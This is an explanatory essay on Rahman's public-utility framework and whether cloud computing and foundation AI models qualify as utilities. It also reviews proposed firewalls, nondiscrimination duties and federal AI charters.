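# Rahman's "The New Utilities" and the regulation of cloud computing and AI as public utilities

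## What does Rahman's "The New Utilities" argue?

A public utility is a business, usually private, that has special legal duties because the public depends on its service and competition does not discipline it enough. The standard American examples are electric companies, water companies and railroads. In *The New Utilities* (2018), an article in the Cardozo Law Review, the American legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman proposed extending the category to banks considered too big to fail, internet service providers, and online platforms such as Google, Amazon and Uber. Writers on AI policy have since made the same kind of argument about cloud computing and the developers of large AI models.

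Rahman asks how the law should treat private firms that control access to essential services. One answer is to use antitrust law, the law against monopolies, to break up such firms or stop them from merging. Rahman considers that answer incomplete because some services work well only when a few large firms provide them. For those services, Rahman wants to revive public utility law, which can let a firm stay large while restricting how it uses its position.

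### A business "affected with a public interest"

The idea is older than electricity or railroads. Around 1670 the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that ferries should be publicly regulated, with each ferryman required to keep to his hours, maintain his boat and charge a reasonable toll. He described such trades as "affected with a public interest". Rossi and Ricks, in *Foreword to Revisiting the Public Utility* (2018), describe how the US Supreme Court drew on Hale in *Munn v. Illinois* in the 1870s to uphold a state's limits on grain elevator charges.

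Railroads were the first American industry to come under utility regulation. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Infrastructure and Democracy*, farmers and small business owners pushed for it because they were angry at discriminatory treatment by the large companies. In 1887 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over railroads as common carriers, meaning businesses that must serve all comers on reasonable terms. Electricity and gas followed early in the twentieth century, under state laws drafted by reformers such as the economist John Commons. In exchange for a monopoly franchise, a company accepted state control of its prices and a duty to serve customers. Telephone companies also came under common-carrier rules. During the New Deal, after a seven-year federal investigation that the history site Bunk describes, Congress regulated ownership as well as prices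 by breaking up the holding companies that controlled much of the electricity industry.

Rahman draws more on the reformers behind these agencies than on the agencies themselves, and explains the reformers' thinking in *Constructing Citizenship* (2018), an essay for the Columbia Law Review. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, complained that the great industrial trusts held a nearly sovereign power over people's livelihoods without the checks that bind a government. Robert Hale (not the Hale of the ferries) and the philosopher John Dewey went further. They argued that the market forces that push wages down or prices up are the sum of thousands of separate bargains, and that the law helps decide who has more bargaining power in each. If the law lets the owner of a town's only water main shut the valve at will, the price that residents agree to pay reflects that legal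 right as well as the cost of water. Lawmakers who change the right are adjusting an arrangement that earlier lawmakers made.

Progressive Era reformers, active around 1900, applied the utility idea to transit and telecommunications, and also to milk, fuel and banking. But in 1934 the Supreme Court dropped the "public interest" category as unworkable in *Nebbia v. New York*, a dispute over milk prices. From the 1970s economists argued that utility regulation kept out competitors and served the firms it was supposed to restrain, and Congress deregulated much of transport and energy. The Regulatory Review's *Reviving the Law of Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022) presents a casebook meant to bring the subject back. It recalls that utility regulation was once central enough that Felix Frankfurter taught it at Harvard for 19 years before joining the Supreme Court. Rahman's article is part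 of the same revival.

### What counts as an infrastructural good

Rahman calls the services at issue infrastructural goods. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale quoted Rahman's definition of the term in a 2017 Jotwell review of a draft that Rahman had circulated as *Private Power, Public Values*. A good must meet all three parts of the definition.

First, infrastructural goods have "scale effects in their production or provision" strong enough to suggest that some concentration is necessary. For example, if a second water company lays its own mains under the same street, the total cost roughly doubles but no new households are reached.

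Second, the goods "unlock and enable a wide variety of downstream economic and social activities". People value a home internet connection mainly because they can use it to apply for jobs, sell furniture or finish schoolwork, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

The last part is that losing access puts users in "a position of potential subordination, exploitation, or vulnerability". Someone whose bank closes their account may have trouble receiving wages or paying rent. The bank also has power over customers whose accounts stay open, because the possibility of closure is enough to make them accept bad terms.

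A business must meet all of the conditions, so many do not qualify. A soft-drink company has large economies of scale, but little else depends on its product. Bread is a necessity, but a customer unhappy with one baker can go to another.

The scale condition is the hardest to define. It requires only "some degree of market or firm concentration", not a monopoly, and Rahman elsewhere counts credit reporting, which a handful of companies control, as infrastructural. The 2018 test is still stricter on this point than the older tradition it draws on. In *Challenging the Curse of Bigness*, an essay for The American Prospect (2016), Rahman notes that Brandeis, Hale and Commons thought a social necessity could justify utility regulation even without economies of scale, which helps to explain why milk was on the list. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for any of its parts. Pasquale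 accepts this in his Jotwell review and treats the list of utilities as a matter of politics, science and law together. Whether broadband belongs with the telephone, for instance, depends partly on whether a rival technology is about to make it competitive and partly on what voters want.

### Firewalls, public obligations and public options

Once a good qualifies, Rahman offers three kinds of rule, which regulators can combine.

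A firewall separates the essential service from other lines of business that might, in Rahman's word, "contaminate" it. The strongest form is structural separation, which bans a firm from owning both. A firewall changes the firm's incentives. For example, a railroad that owns no coal mine has no reason to delay coal from mines it would otherwise compete with, so the regulator does not have to catch it doing so.

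Rahman divides public obligations, which are duties on the provider, into negative and positive. Negative obligations forbid discrimination and unfair differences in price. Pasquale's example is a cable company that wants to charge a customer more because it dislikes the customer's politics. Positive obligations require the provider to do things that might not be profitable, such as extending affordable service to people the market has not served.

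A public option is a cheaper, basic version of the service from a provider that the government runs or charters. It gives customers an alternative and gives everyone a benchmark, which reformers in the 1930s called a yardstick. If the public provider can deliver power at a certain price, a private company charging twice as much has to justify the difference. Franklin Roosevelt used this reasoning to support the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer.

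Rahman's 2016 essay had a slightly different trio: antitrust, utility regulation and public options. It treated firewalls mostly as a form of antitrust. The later article counts them as a tool of utility regulation and treats antitrust as a complement to that regulation.

### Banks, broadband and platforms

Rahman develops the framework through two policy fights of the 2010s, over banks and broadband, and then extends it to platforms.

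The banks in question are those whose collapse would do so much damage that governments feel bound to rescue them. The American Prospect essay explains what treating them as utilities would mean. Its model for a firewall is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banking from investment banking so that losses in one would not freeze the other. Its model for obligations is the other New Deal banking rules, under which the government insured deposits and capped the interest that banks could pay on savings. Banking became a dull, dependable business with modest profits. Rahman would move back toward that arrangement by making banks fund themselves with more capital, and by extending insurance, in exchange for limits on risk, to money-market funds and similar institutions outside the banking rules.

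Some evidence supports the view that dull banking was safer. Prasad Krishnamurthy, in an article that Rossi and Ricks summarize, observes that banking was remarkably stable under the New Deal's strict limits on competition and became less stable as those limits eroded. He concedes that the limits gave banks socially costly profits, and claims only that the stability may have been worth that cost. The timing alone does not show that the limits caused the stability, since much else in finance changed over the same decades.

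Net neutrality, the principle that an internet service provider should carry all traffic on equal terms, is the closest fit to the old utility law. A company such as Comcast stands between its subscribers and everyone who wants to reach them. It can slow down a video service that competes with its own cable channels, or sell faster delivery, which hurts small entrants most. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reclassified broadband providers as telecommunications carriers and banned these practices. Rahman reads the decision as Progressive Era utility law applied in a new setting. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, shortly before the article came out.

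The legal scholar Christopher Yoo doubts that the analogy holds. As Rossi and Ricks report, he argues that common carriage has worked for water, gas and electricity because they are uniform commodities with simple interfaces, settled technology, existing networks and steady demand. Broadband fits none of these conditions well. Yoo adds that a ban on discrimination is not enough when the carrier also competes with its customers, because it can exclude rivals by charging everybody the same very high price. The regulator then has to control prices too. This is a serious objection to relying on nondiscrimination rules without rate-setting, but it also supports Rahman's firewalls, which remove the carrier's reason to exclude rivals.

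Platforms are the newest of the three cases. Rahman had already written about them in a 2015 Boston Review forum. The magazine's editors, Chasman and Cohen (2015), summed up the message as a call to look at power as well as prices. In that essay Rahman granted that companies such as Uber and Airbnb "are not, strictly speaking, monopolies", a line that Bollier, one of the respondents, highlighted. These companies' power comes from standing between two groups who need each other, and they can take a large cut from either side.

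Rahman described possible remedies in *Monopoly Men*, a 2017 Boston Review essay. A firewall would let Amazon run the marketplace or sell its own goods, but not both, because it can see which of its sellers' products do well and then undercut them. A public obligation of "search neutrality" would require Google to follow standards when it removes sites from its results, and would bar it from presenting paid placement as neutral ranking. Rahman is more tentative about public options, saying that creating one is not always feasible or desirable.

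### Power over dependent users

Economists usually give a narrower reason for regulating utilities. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose that a water network costs $10 million to lay and $1 to deliver each unit, and that a town uses a million units. One company would spend $11 million, while two companies with separate pipes would spend $21 million. Competition would therefore waste $10 million on a second network. But a single unregulated company can charge well above the $11 that each unit costs, and some people who would have paid $11 go without. So the regulator permits the monopoly and caps the price.

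For Rahman the main problem is domination, and the inefficiency that a correct price cures in this account is secondary. A passage from the article, which Rahman quotes in the Columbia essay, defines domination as "the accumulation of arbitrary authority unchecked by the ordinary mechanisms of political accountability". The term comes from republican political theory, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A town with only one water company is at the mercy of the people who run it, even if they are kind and charge fair prices. Brandeis had made the same complaint about the trusts when he wrote that a benevolent absolutism is still absolutism.

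The economist's approach and Rahman's can lead to different conclusions about the same firm. Low prices address the economist's concern but not Rahman's, so Amazon can be cheap and still be a candidate for regulation. The remedies also differ, since a price cap doesn't help a seller whom the platform has dropped without explanation.

This breadth makes Rahman's argument somewhat less precise. Richard Markovits, whose contribution Rossi and Ricks also summarize, warns that regulators who act on a general public interest, without identifying the particular market failure, can misallocate resources and hurt consumers and workers as well as investors. He notes that price regulation is known to make some firms overinvest in durable assets. This is a fair objection to using Rahman's test to set rates, because a regulator who knows that users are vulnerable still does not know what price to set.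 The objection is weaker against the other tools of public utility regulation, and Markovits thinks that public ownership is sometimes better than regulating a private firm's prices. Natural monopoly is not a secure baseline for comparison either. McNish (2026) finds that the concept emerged and nearly died out between 1875 and 1950, and regards its survival since then as unhelpful.

Rahman's other point of comparison is Brett Frischmann, a legal scholar who analyzes the economics of infrastructure from the demand side. In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, Frischmann (2005) observes that roads, lakes and basic research are valuable mainly as inputs to other activities, many of which benefit people who pay nothing for them. For example, a scientist who builds on a published result may help patients she will never meet. An owner who charges for access to the result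 cannot collect from those patients, so the owner favors uses that bring in money, and some other uses that would benefit society don't happen. Frischmann concludes that there are strong economic grounds for keeping such resources open to all, regardless of how people intend to use them.

The second part of Rahman's definition is close to Frischmann's idea, and Rahman credits him for it. The other two parts differ. Frischmann looks at whether many people can use a resource at once without using it up, while Rahman looks at whether the provider has to be large. Frischmann measures success by social welfare and worries about benefits that never arise. Rahman adds a concern for users who need the service and know that the provider can withdraw it. The difference is not enormous, since Frischmann has also connected infrastructure to the philosopher Amartya Sen's work on what people are able to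 do and be. But a wise private owner who kept everything open would satisfy Frischmann's theory, while Rahman would still ask who could make the owner keep it open.

### The companion essays of 2018

Rahman published two shorter essays on the subject in the same year. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (Rahman, 2018) restates the test as scale, necessity and vulnerability, and keeps much the same tools. It adds a demand that regulators themselves answer to the public more democratically.

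The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, one of the essay's cases, explains why. State-appointed officials running the bankrupt city switched its water supply without treating the new water against corrosion, and lead from the pipes poisoned residents. Users can depend on a public body as much as on a company, and be just as unable to restrain it. The demand for accountability also bears on the most common complaint about utility law, which Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, raised in answering Rahman in the 2015 forum. He argued that regulated industries had repeatedly captured their regulators and used the rules to keep out competitors. More democratic agencies might resist capture better, though the history Thierer points to gives reason for doubt.

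Rahman's other essay, *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018), addresses the objection that platforms look too open and decentralized to be utilities. Rahman replies that they hold three kinds of power that are easy to miss. Transmission power is control over the movement of goods or data, as with Amazon's delivery network. Gatekeeping power is control over the way into an otherwise open space. For example, anyone can put up a website, but most visitors arrive through a search engine. Firms have scoring power when other people act on their ratings, as when lenders use credit bureaus' scores to help decide who gets a loan.

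Two years later, Rahman and Zephyr Teachout addressed the regulation of how utilities make their money, which the earlier work had treated lightly. In *From Private Bads to Public Goods* (2020), they propose that no essential infrastructure should be funded by surveillance or targeted advertising. They compare this ban to old limits on what utilities could charge, and expect platforms to charge fees instead. They calculate that Facebook, with revenue of $55 billion and 2.2 billion users, was then earning about $25 a year from each user, so the fees could be small. They also remark in passing, when discussing the spread of technology companies into public services, that Amazon had become the dominant supplier of cloud computing to American governments.

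## Do cloud computing and frontier AI meet Rahman's test?

Rahman wrote about banks, broadband and online platforms. AI products depend on a different set of firms, arranged in layers that the industry calls the AI stack. Chip companies such as Nvidia design processors, cloud companies install them in data centers and rent out the computing power, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models. Other businesses build applications on the models. Cloud computing meets all three of Rahman's conditions, though it meets the scale condition only because Rahman worded it loosely. Foundation models, as these large general-purpose models are called, clearly enable a lot of downstream activity, but so far most of their users have alternatives.

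### The computer utility of the 1960s

The idea of computing as a utility is older than the personal computer. In the early 1960s, only large corporations, universities and government agencies could afford a computer. Engineers at MIT and elsewhere developed time-sharing, which divided a computer's processing time into very short slices so that many people could use it at once over telephone lines. Robert Fano, who led the MIT project, compared this to an electricity distribution system. Werbach (2011) recounts in *The Network Utility* that computer scientists soon spoke routinely of a coming "computer utility".

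The economics of the time seemed to favor monopoly. Under Grosch's law, then an influential rule of thumb, a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. A $2 million machine would therefore do four times the work of a $1 million machine, and one large installation would always provide computing at a lower price than several small ones.

The question came before regulators in a dispute over telephone lines. Bunker Ramo, a company that sent stock prices to brokers' offices, wanted to let brokers place trades and send each other messages over the same system. AT&T and Western Union refused to provide the lines, arguing that Bunker Ramo was selling a communications service that only regulated carriers could offer. Western Union then introduced its own nearly identical service.

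Partly in response, the FCC opened an inquiry in 1966, and in 1971 it decided to leave data processing unregulated because it found the business "essentially competitive". More than 800 service bureaus were selling data processing, a newcomer needed little capital, and the market was growing quickly. But the FCC allowed carriers such as Western Union to sell data processing only through separate companies, and a 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out altogether. Werbach credits these decisions with letting the personal computer and the internet develop outside the telephone companies' control.

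Grosch's law eventually failed, and small computers became so cheap that for decades few people needed a computer utility. This is a reason to be cautious about regulating an industry because of its current cost structure. But the FCC's reasons for staying out have also weakened. Although the market is still growing quickly, three companies now dominate it, and a serious competitor needs billions of dollars.

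### Cloud computing

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of the $143 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) puts Microsoft's share at 20 percent. For comparison, Ramzanali (2025) calculates in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that the three largest American airlines hold 63 percent of their market, the three largest broadband providers 68 percent, and the three largest banks 35 percent.

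Google gained three percentage points of the market in the year to the third quarter and AWS lost three, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Spending in that quarter was $168 billion, up 55 percent from a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). AWS still led with revenue of $46 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), a little over a quarter of the total. Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

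A new provider has to pay for scarce chips, large buildings, and enough electricity and water to run them. CoreWeave, the best known of the newer AI cloud companies, had a market value of $48 billion in May 2025, and Ramzanali puts the value of the big three at about forty times that. Larger providers can also spread the cost of software over more customers, which lowers their cost per customer.

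None of this makes cloud computing a natural monopoly. A cloud company builds more data centers as its existing ones fill up, so a rival's data centers don't duplicate existing capacity the way a second water main would. Two companies with fifty data centers each may have only slightly higher costs than one company with a hundred. Three giants have coexisted for more than a decade, so the technology seems to favor a few large providers rather than a single one. That is enough to meet Rahman's scale condition, which requires only some concentration.

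Ramzanali, however, attributes part of the concentration to the cloud companies' own conduct, such as discounts that discourage customers from leaving. That kind of concentration is profitable for the providers but isn't necessary for cheap computing. To the extent that such conduct explains their market shares, it strengthens the case for antitrust and weakens the case for utility regulation.

The condition about downstream uses is the easiest to satisfy. Ramzanali's main example in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* is an AWS outage in October 2025 that took down WhatsApp, Signal, Reddit and Snapchat. Some people couldn't reach their bank accounts, and others couldn't change the temperature of their internet-connected beds. Ramzanali describes the outage as minor and blames human error. An accident like this shows how much depends on one supplier, but not that the supplier can exploit its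 customers.

The answer depends mostly on how hard it is to leave a cloud provider. Ramzanali describes several barriers, including egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems. Moving data does cost money, but providers don't charge separately for bringing it in. Some have announced plans to phase out egress fees, though Ramzanali expects this to have a limited effect because other charges can replace them. For example, Microsoft charges more for Office licenses when a customer moves data out of its cloud.

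Proprietary interfaces are probably a bigger obstacle. Each large provider sells hundreds of services, with its own tools and ways for programs to use them. A company that has built its software around one provider's database has to rewrite code, retrain staff and replace connections to other products before it can switch providers.

Committed-spend discounts add a financial penalty for switching providers. Suppose a retailer promises to spend $10 million with one provider over three years in return for a lower price, then finds after a year that a rival would do a third of its work for less. If moving that work leaves the retailer short of its commitment, it may have to pay the difference. The rival therefore has to compete with computing the retailer has already agreed to buy. Providers negotiate these discounts privately, which makes it hard for customers to compare prices.

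Authorities in four countries looked into these practices in 2022 and 2023. The Dutch and Japanese competition authorities, reporting in May and June 2022, both described large economies of scale, and the Dutch authority also found that customers rarely switch from one provider's family of services to another's. In June 2023 the French authority calculated that AWS, Microsoft and Google had captured 80 percent of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. It also criticized cloud credits, the free computing that providers give to startups, because startups receive them while making technical choices that are hard to reverse. Smaller providers can't afford to match the offers. In October 2023 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated that AWS and Microsoft together held 70 to 80 percent of the British market in 2022, and it found profits well above the level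 it would expect under competition.

High profits and low switching are indirect evidence of power over customers. A more direct example comes from the US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to Ramzanali, the commission found that one large provider had moved a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a major AI partner. This is close to what Rahman means by vulnerability, because the provider decided whether the startup could do its work, even though the startup still had an account and perhaps a fair price.

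Many customers don't feel trapped. In August 2026 The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, published a survey titled *Competition, Innovation, and Market Structure in India's AI Ecosystem*. According to Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026), 74.5 percent of the AI developers surveyed said they had enough choice among providers of computing power. The survey had only 308 respondents, including business users and consumers as well as developers, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). But India's competition authority found that AWS, Microsoft and Google control nearly 65 percent of the country's market for computing power, according to The India Forum.

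The two findings are compatible. A developer choosing a first provider has at least three large companies competing for its business, and they may offer free credits. The same developer may have far less choice three years later, when its software depends on one provider's tools. The survey is good evidence that newcomers have options, but without a question about switching, it doesn't show whether they keep them. Cloud computing meets Rahman's vulnerability condition for established customers, especially smaller ones that can't negotiate their own terms.

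### Foundation models

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tend toward natural monopoly. A developer must pay the full cost of training a model before it has any customers, but serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. If training costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10 a year, a developer with 100 million users spends $20 per user in the first year, while a rival with an equally good model and 10 million users spends $110. The larger developer can charge a price that would ruin the rival and still make a profit, which it can spend on training its next model.

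Vipra and Korinek limited this claim to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. They expected intense competition among less capable models. The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman went further in his 2023 testimony to a US Senate forum, *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*. He claimed that machine learning itself has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, "even under narrow definitions". He cited a 2022 article by Tejas Narechania, another legal scholar.

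The AI market of late 2026 doesn't look like a natural monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trade first place, and the price of a given level of capability keeps falling. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. Vipra and Korinek were right about competition behind the frontier, but no company has taken a lasting lead at the frontier.

One likely reason is that models go out of date quickly. A water company lays its mains once and uses them for decades, whereas an AI developer has to keep paying to train new models, and each generation gives its rivals another chance to catch up. Serving customers is also expensive. A model that works for hours on a software task uses a lot of computing power, so a developer's computing bill rises sharply along with its revenue as it gains customers.

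A third reason is that some of the competition depends on investment by the cloud companies. By 2025, according to Ramzanali, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had bought about 14 percent of Anthropic. If investors provided less money, some frontier developers might have to stop, and Vipra and Korinek's prediction would then look early rather than wrong. For now, high training costs keep the number of frontier developers small, which arguably satisfies Rahman's scale condition. The evidence is weaker than it is for cloud computing, because models slightly less capable than the frontier ones are good substitutes.

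Foundation models enable a wide range of other activities, which is why Sitaraman compares both them and cloud computing to electricity. The India Forum reports that, according to a study by India's competition authority, about two thirds of Indian AI startups work on applications and only 3 percent develop foundation models. This suggests that many firms depend on models made by others.

It is harder to show that these firms are at the mercy of their suppliers. A business that uses one company's model to process text can often switch to another's with small changes to its code, although it has to test the results again. More than 79 percent of the developers in The Dialogue's survey considered open-source models at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones. But a developer who downloads a model still needs computers to run it on and may have to rent them from one of the three big cloud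 companies.

Some users are more vulnerable. Sitaraman points to application makers that buy access to a model from a company selling a competing application. That company could charge them more, copy their product or cut them off. A customer tied to one cloud may also have a narrower choice of models. Ramzanali found that in August 2025 only Microsoft's cloud offered OpenAI's GPT-5 as a built-in service, while Anthropic's Claude models were built into Amazon's and Google's clouds. Customers could run almost any model elsewhere, but with more effort. For most users, then, foundation models don't yet meet the vulnerability condition. Where users are vulnerable, the cause is often the cloud contract or the model company's own applications.

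### The technology industry's definition of a utility

A different objection is that Rahman's test doesn't describe public utilities. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, makes this argument on its competition policy site, DisCo, where *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* lists four criteria that distinguish a utility from an ordinary business.

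A utility sells an essential commodity, such as electricity, that is usually the same whoever supplies it, so suppliers can compete on little except price. Companies whose products differ can also compete on quality and features. CCIA argues that transport and telecommunications no longer needed utility regulation once customers could choose between different versions of the service.

A utility also delivers its product over an expensive physical network, such as pipes under city streets, that uses public rights-of-way. Because customers usually have no other supplier, the utility generally provides "full requirements" service, meaning it supplies as much as each customer reasonably needs. Finally, a utility operates under a government franchise or similar authorization.

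CCIA concludes that search engines, social media and other websites meet none of these criteria. It argues that people can live without them, that each one is different, and that a few friends can start one in a garage, which they couldn't do with a gas company.

CCIA was writing about websites, and its point about cheap entry doesn't carry over to global cloud companies, which spend billions on data centers. Basic computing power is also fairly close to a commodity. Ramzanali quotes a Congressional Research Service report that compares the way customers receive it to the supply of water and electricity. But cloud computing still fails CCIA's test as a whole, because data centers mostly stand on private land, providers ration chips when supplies are short, and no American regulator grants a cloud franchise.

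Rahman's framework suggests a reply. Two of the criteria, full service and government authorization, are largely legal consequences of classifying a business as a utility. If authorization were a precondition, no new industry could qualify. The right-of-way criterion has a similar weakness. The grain elevators in *Munn v. Illinois* were private buildings, regulated because so much trade had to pass through them. Rahman's conditions are meant to identify the reason for regulating, which in that case was dependence on a few owners.

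Sitaraman reasons from past cases in the same way. He argues that cloud computing and AI models resemble transport, telecommunications, energy and banking, and that Congress regulated each of those industries with a law written to fit it. On this view, lawmakers have always decided what counts as a utility by analogy. The history Werbach recounts gives this some support. In 1928 the legal scholar Gustavus Robinson observed that courts had extended the category to grain elevators, stockyards and a cold storage business "by the method of real or fictional analogy". Robinson meant this as a criticism, and it is still a good one, because almost any large business can qualify if a loose resemblance is enough. The Supreme Court abandoned the category in 1934 for much the same reason. Rahman's test improves on bare analogy because it at least specifies which resemblances matter.

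This reply is weaker against CCIA's commodity criterion than against the other criteria. Uniformity matters in practice because a regulator can easily check that two customers are getting the same electricity at the same price. It would be much harder to check that two customers are getting equally good service from an AI model that changes every few months. This is a bigger problem for regulating models than for regulating basic computing power.

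### Datasets as infrastructure

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the debate has paid too little attention to data. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), she argues that the very large datasets behind AI models are quickly becoming infrastructure. She expects the models to become infrastructure too, but wants lawmakers to consider them separately from the datasets.

Cohen argues that infrastructure, besides being widely used, shapes what people do and goes unnoticed until it breaks. She writes that the owner of a road can control the traffic on that road, while the owner of mapping data can redirect traffic across a whole city. Training data similarly shapes AI models. Much of it comes from online platforms designed to hold people's attention, so it contains a great deal of advertising, provocation and rumor. Cohen argues that this helps explain why models state falsehoods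 confidently and sometimes produce cruel or antisocial material.

Public utility law isn't well suited to this problem because its traditional tools give people access to a service on fair terms but leave the provider to decide how to design the system and what to put into it. Cohen compares this to the electricity grid. A regulator can make sure every household has affordable power while the utility burns coal to produce it, and the United States needed separate environmental laws to limit the pollution. Similarly, a rule that opened a large training dataset to every developer would help new companies compete but also spread whatever is wrong with the data.

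Cohen's account of the harm is partly conjecture. AI companies keep the details of their training data secret, and she infers its effects from the kinds of websites it comes from. The companies also filter the data and train their models further on human feedback, which could weaken the link she describes. Comparing models trained on different data would provide stronger evidence. Her point about the limits of utility law doesn't depend on that link, however. Rahman's conditions can identify a dataset that many developers need and only a few companies control, but they don't address the data's quality.

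## Who has applied the utility idea to AI, and what rules do they propose?

Most detailed proposals for regulating AI as a public utility draw on the older American tradition of utility law and make little use of Rahman's article. Many come from one research center, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Ganesh Sitaraman directs, so there are fewer independent views than papers. Together, the proposals use all three of Rahman's tools: firewalls, public obligations and public options.

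### Rahman's place in the AI debate

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the clearest link to Rahman. They cite *The New Utilities* in a footnote as an example of applying utility law to technology platforms, and they thank Rahman for conversations and suggestions. But they take their regulatory tools mainly from *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, the 2022 casebook Sitaraman wrote with three other scholars.

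In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali, who runs AI policy at the Vanderbilt center, relies on the same casebook and on an article about separating platforms from commerce by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but does not cite Rahman. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) model *AI Neutrality* on net neutrality, which the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed for broadband in 2003. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants federal charters for AI companies, modeled on those of national banks.

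Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, again identifies utilities by analogy, but lists features they tend to share. They are usually services that people use to do other things, and competition among their providers tends to work badly. One possible reason is natural monopoly, and another is what he calls a functional monopoly, which a firm can have over particular customers because switching would cost them too much. Established cloud customers fit this description well. Under Rahman's test, high switching costs would help show that users are vulnerable, but the service would also need scale effects to qualify, so Sitaraman's category is wider.

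AI companies also use the language of utilities. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as seeing "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". A company can sell a metered service like this without accepting any of a utility's legal duties.

Rahman does not appear to have applied the 2018 framework to cloud computing or AI models since then, apart from a passing remark about Amazon in the 2020 essay with Teachout.

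### Firewalls between cloud and AI

Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a company renting out computing power could not also own AI models or applications. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods they had a stake in. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than a ban on favoritism, because a regulator only has to find out what a company owns. They leave open whether courts, agencies or Congress should impose it.

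Ramzanali turns the idea into a draft federal bill. Cloud companies sell raw computing power and storage, tools for building software, and finished software such as email. Ramzanali considers it impractical to separate the first two, so the bill treats them together. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no provider of computing power or software-building tools could own or control a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, or one that sells finished software online. Providers also could not share directors or staff with such businesses.

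The ban would force Google to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models, and Microsoft to give up either its cloud business or the online version of Office. Because it covers businesses that merely use AI models, it would probably also separate Amazon's cloud business from its retail business. The only exception is for AI that a provider uses to improve its own cloud operations.

The bill also covers minority investments that let a company see another's competitively sensitive information or influence its strategic decisions. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic could be covered, depending on their terms. But the bill exempts companies that build data centers only for their own use, as Meta does. A developer rich enough to build its own computing capacity could therefore remain integrated unless it also rented capacity to others.

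Ramzanali argues that shareholders need not lose from a breakup, since they would receive shares in the separated company or the proceeds of its sale. Some investors have long thought that Amazon's cloud would be worth more on its own, partly because retailers may hesitate to buy computing from a competitor.

Jayapal's plan, the National AI Charter Act, would make a firewall one condition of a license. In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), her office says the plan combines bank-style supervision with the kind of testing required for nuclear materials. She released it as a framework for legislation on October 1, 2026, but had not introduced a bill as of late November.

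Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also oversee compliance and manage federal safety testing. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and chartered AI companies could not run search engines or social media. The plan would also ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles, which companies could otherwise use to recreate the same ties by contract.

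Jayapal's firewall, read literally, is stricter than Ramzanali's because it would stop a model developer from owning data centers even for its own use. But the framework doesn't define "AI company" or specify how the split would apply to particular corporate structures, so it isn't yet clear which firms would have to sell what.

Much of the plan goes beyond utility law. It would put union and public-interest representatives on company boards, require federal approval of high-risk systems before release, and let federal inspectors order an emergency shutdown. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that the government would close companies that break the terms and executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offenses. The charter still resembles a utility franchise, because a company would need public permission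 to operate and have to accept public conditions in return.

### Obligations on cloud companies

A firewall does not stop an independent cloud company from overcharging customers or refusing to serve them, so Narechania and Sitaraman add nondiscrimination duties and sometimes price controls. Cloud providers would have to serve all customers at uniform, published prices. The same duty could apply to companies that design and manufacture chips while chips are scarce.

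Ramzanali's bill would bar cloud providers from discriminating among similarly situated customers in access, price or quality. The rule would also cover a provider's own businesses and the companies it invests in. It would have prevented a case in the FTC's 2025 report, in which a startup lost its place in the queue for chips.

The bill would also bar providers from offering volume discounts or free credits, charging egress fees, or using confidential information about customers to develop competing products. They would have to publish all their prices. The ban on credits would deprive startups of free computing, which many of them value, but make it easier for them to leave a provider later.

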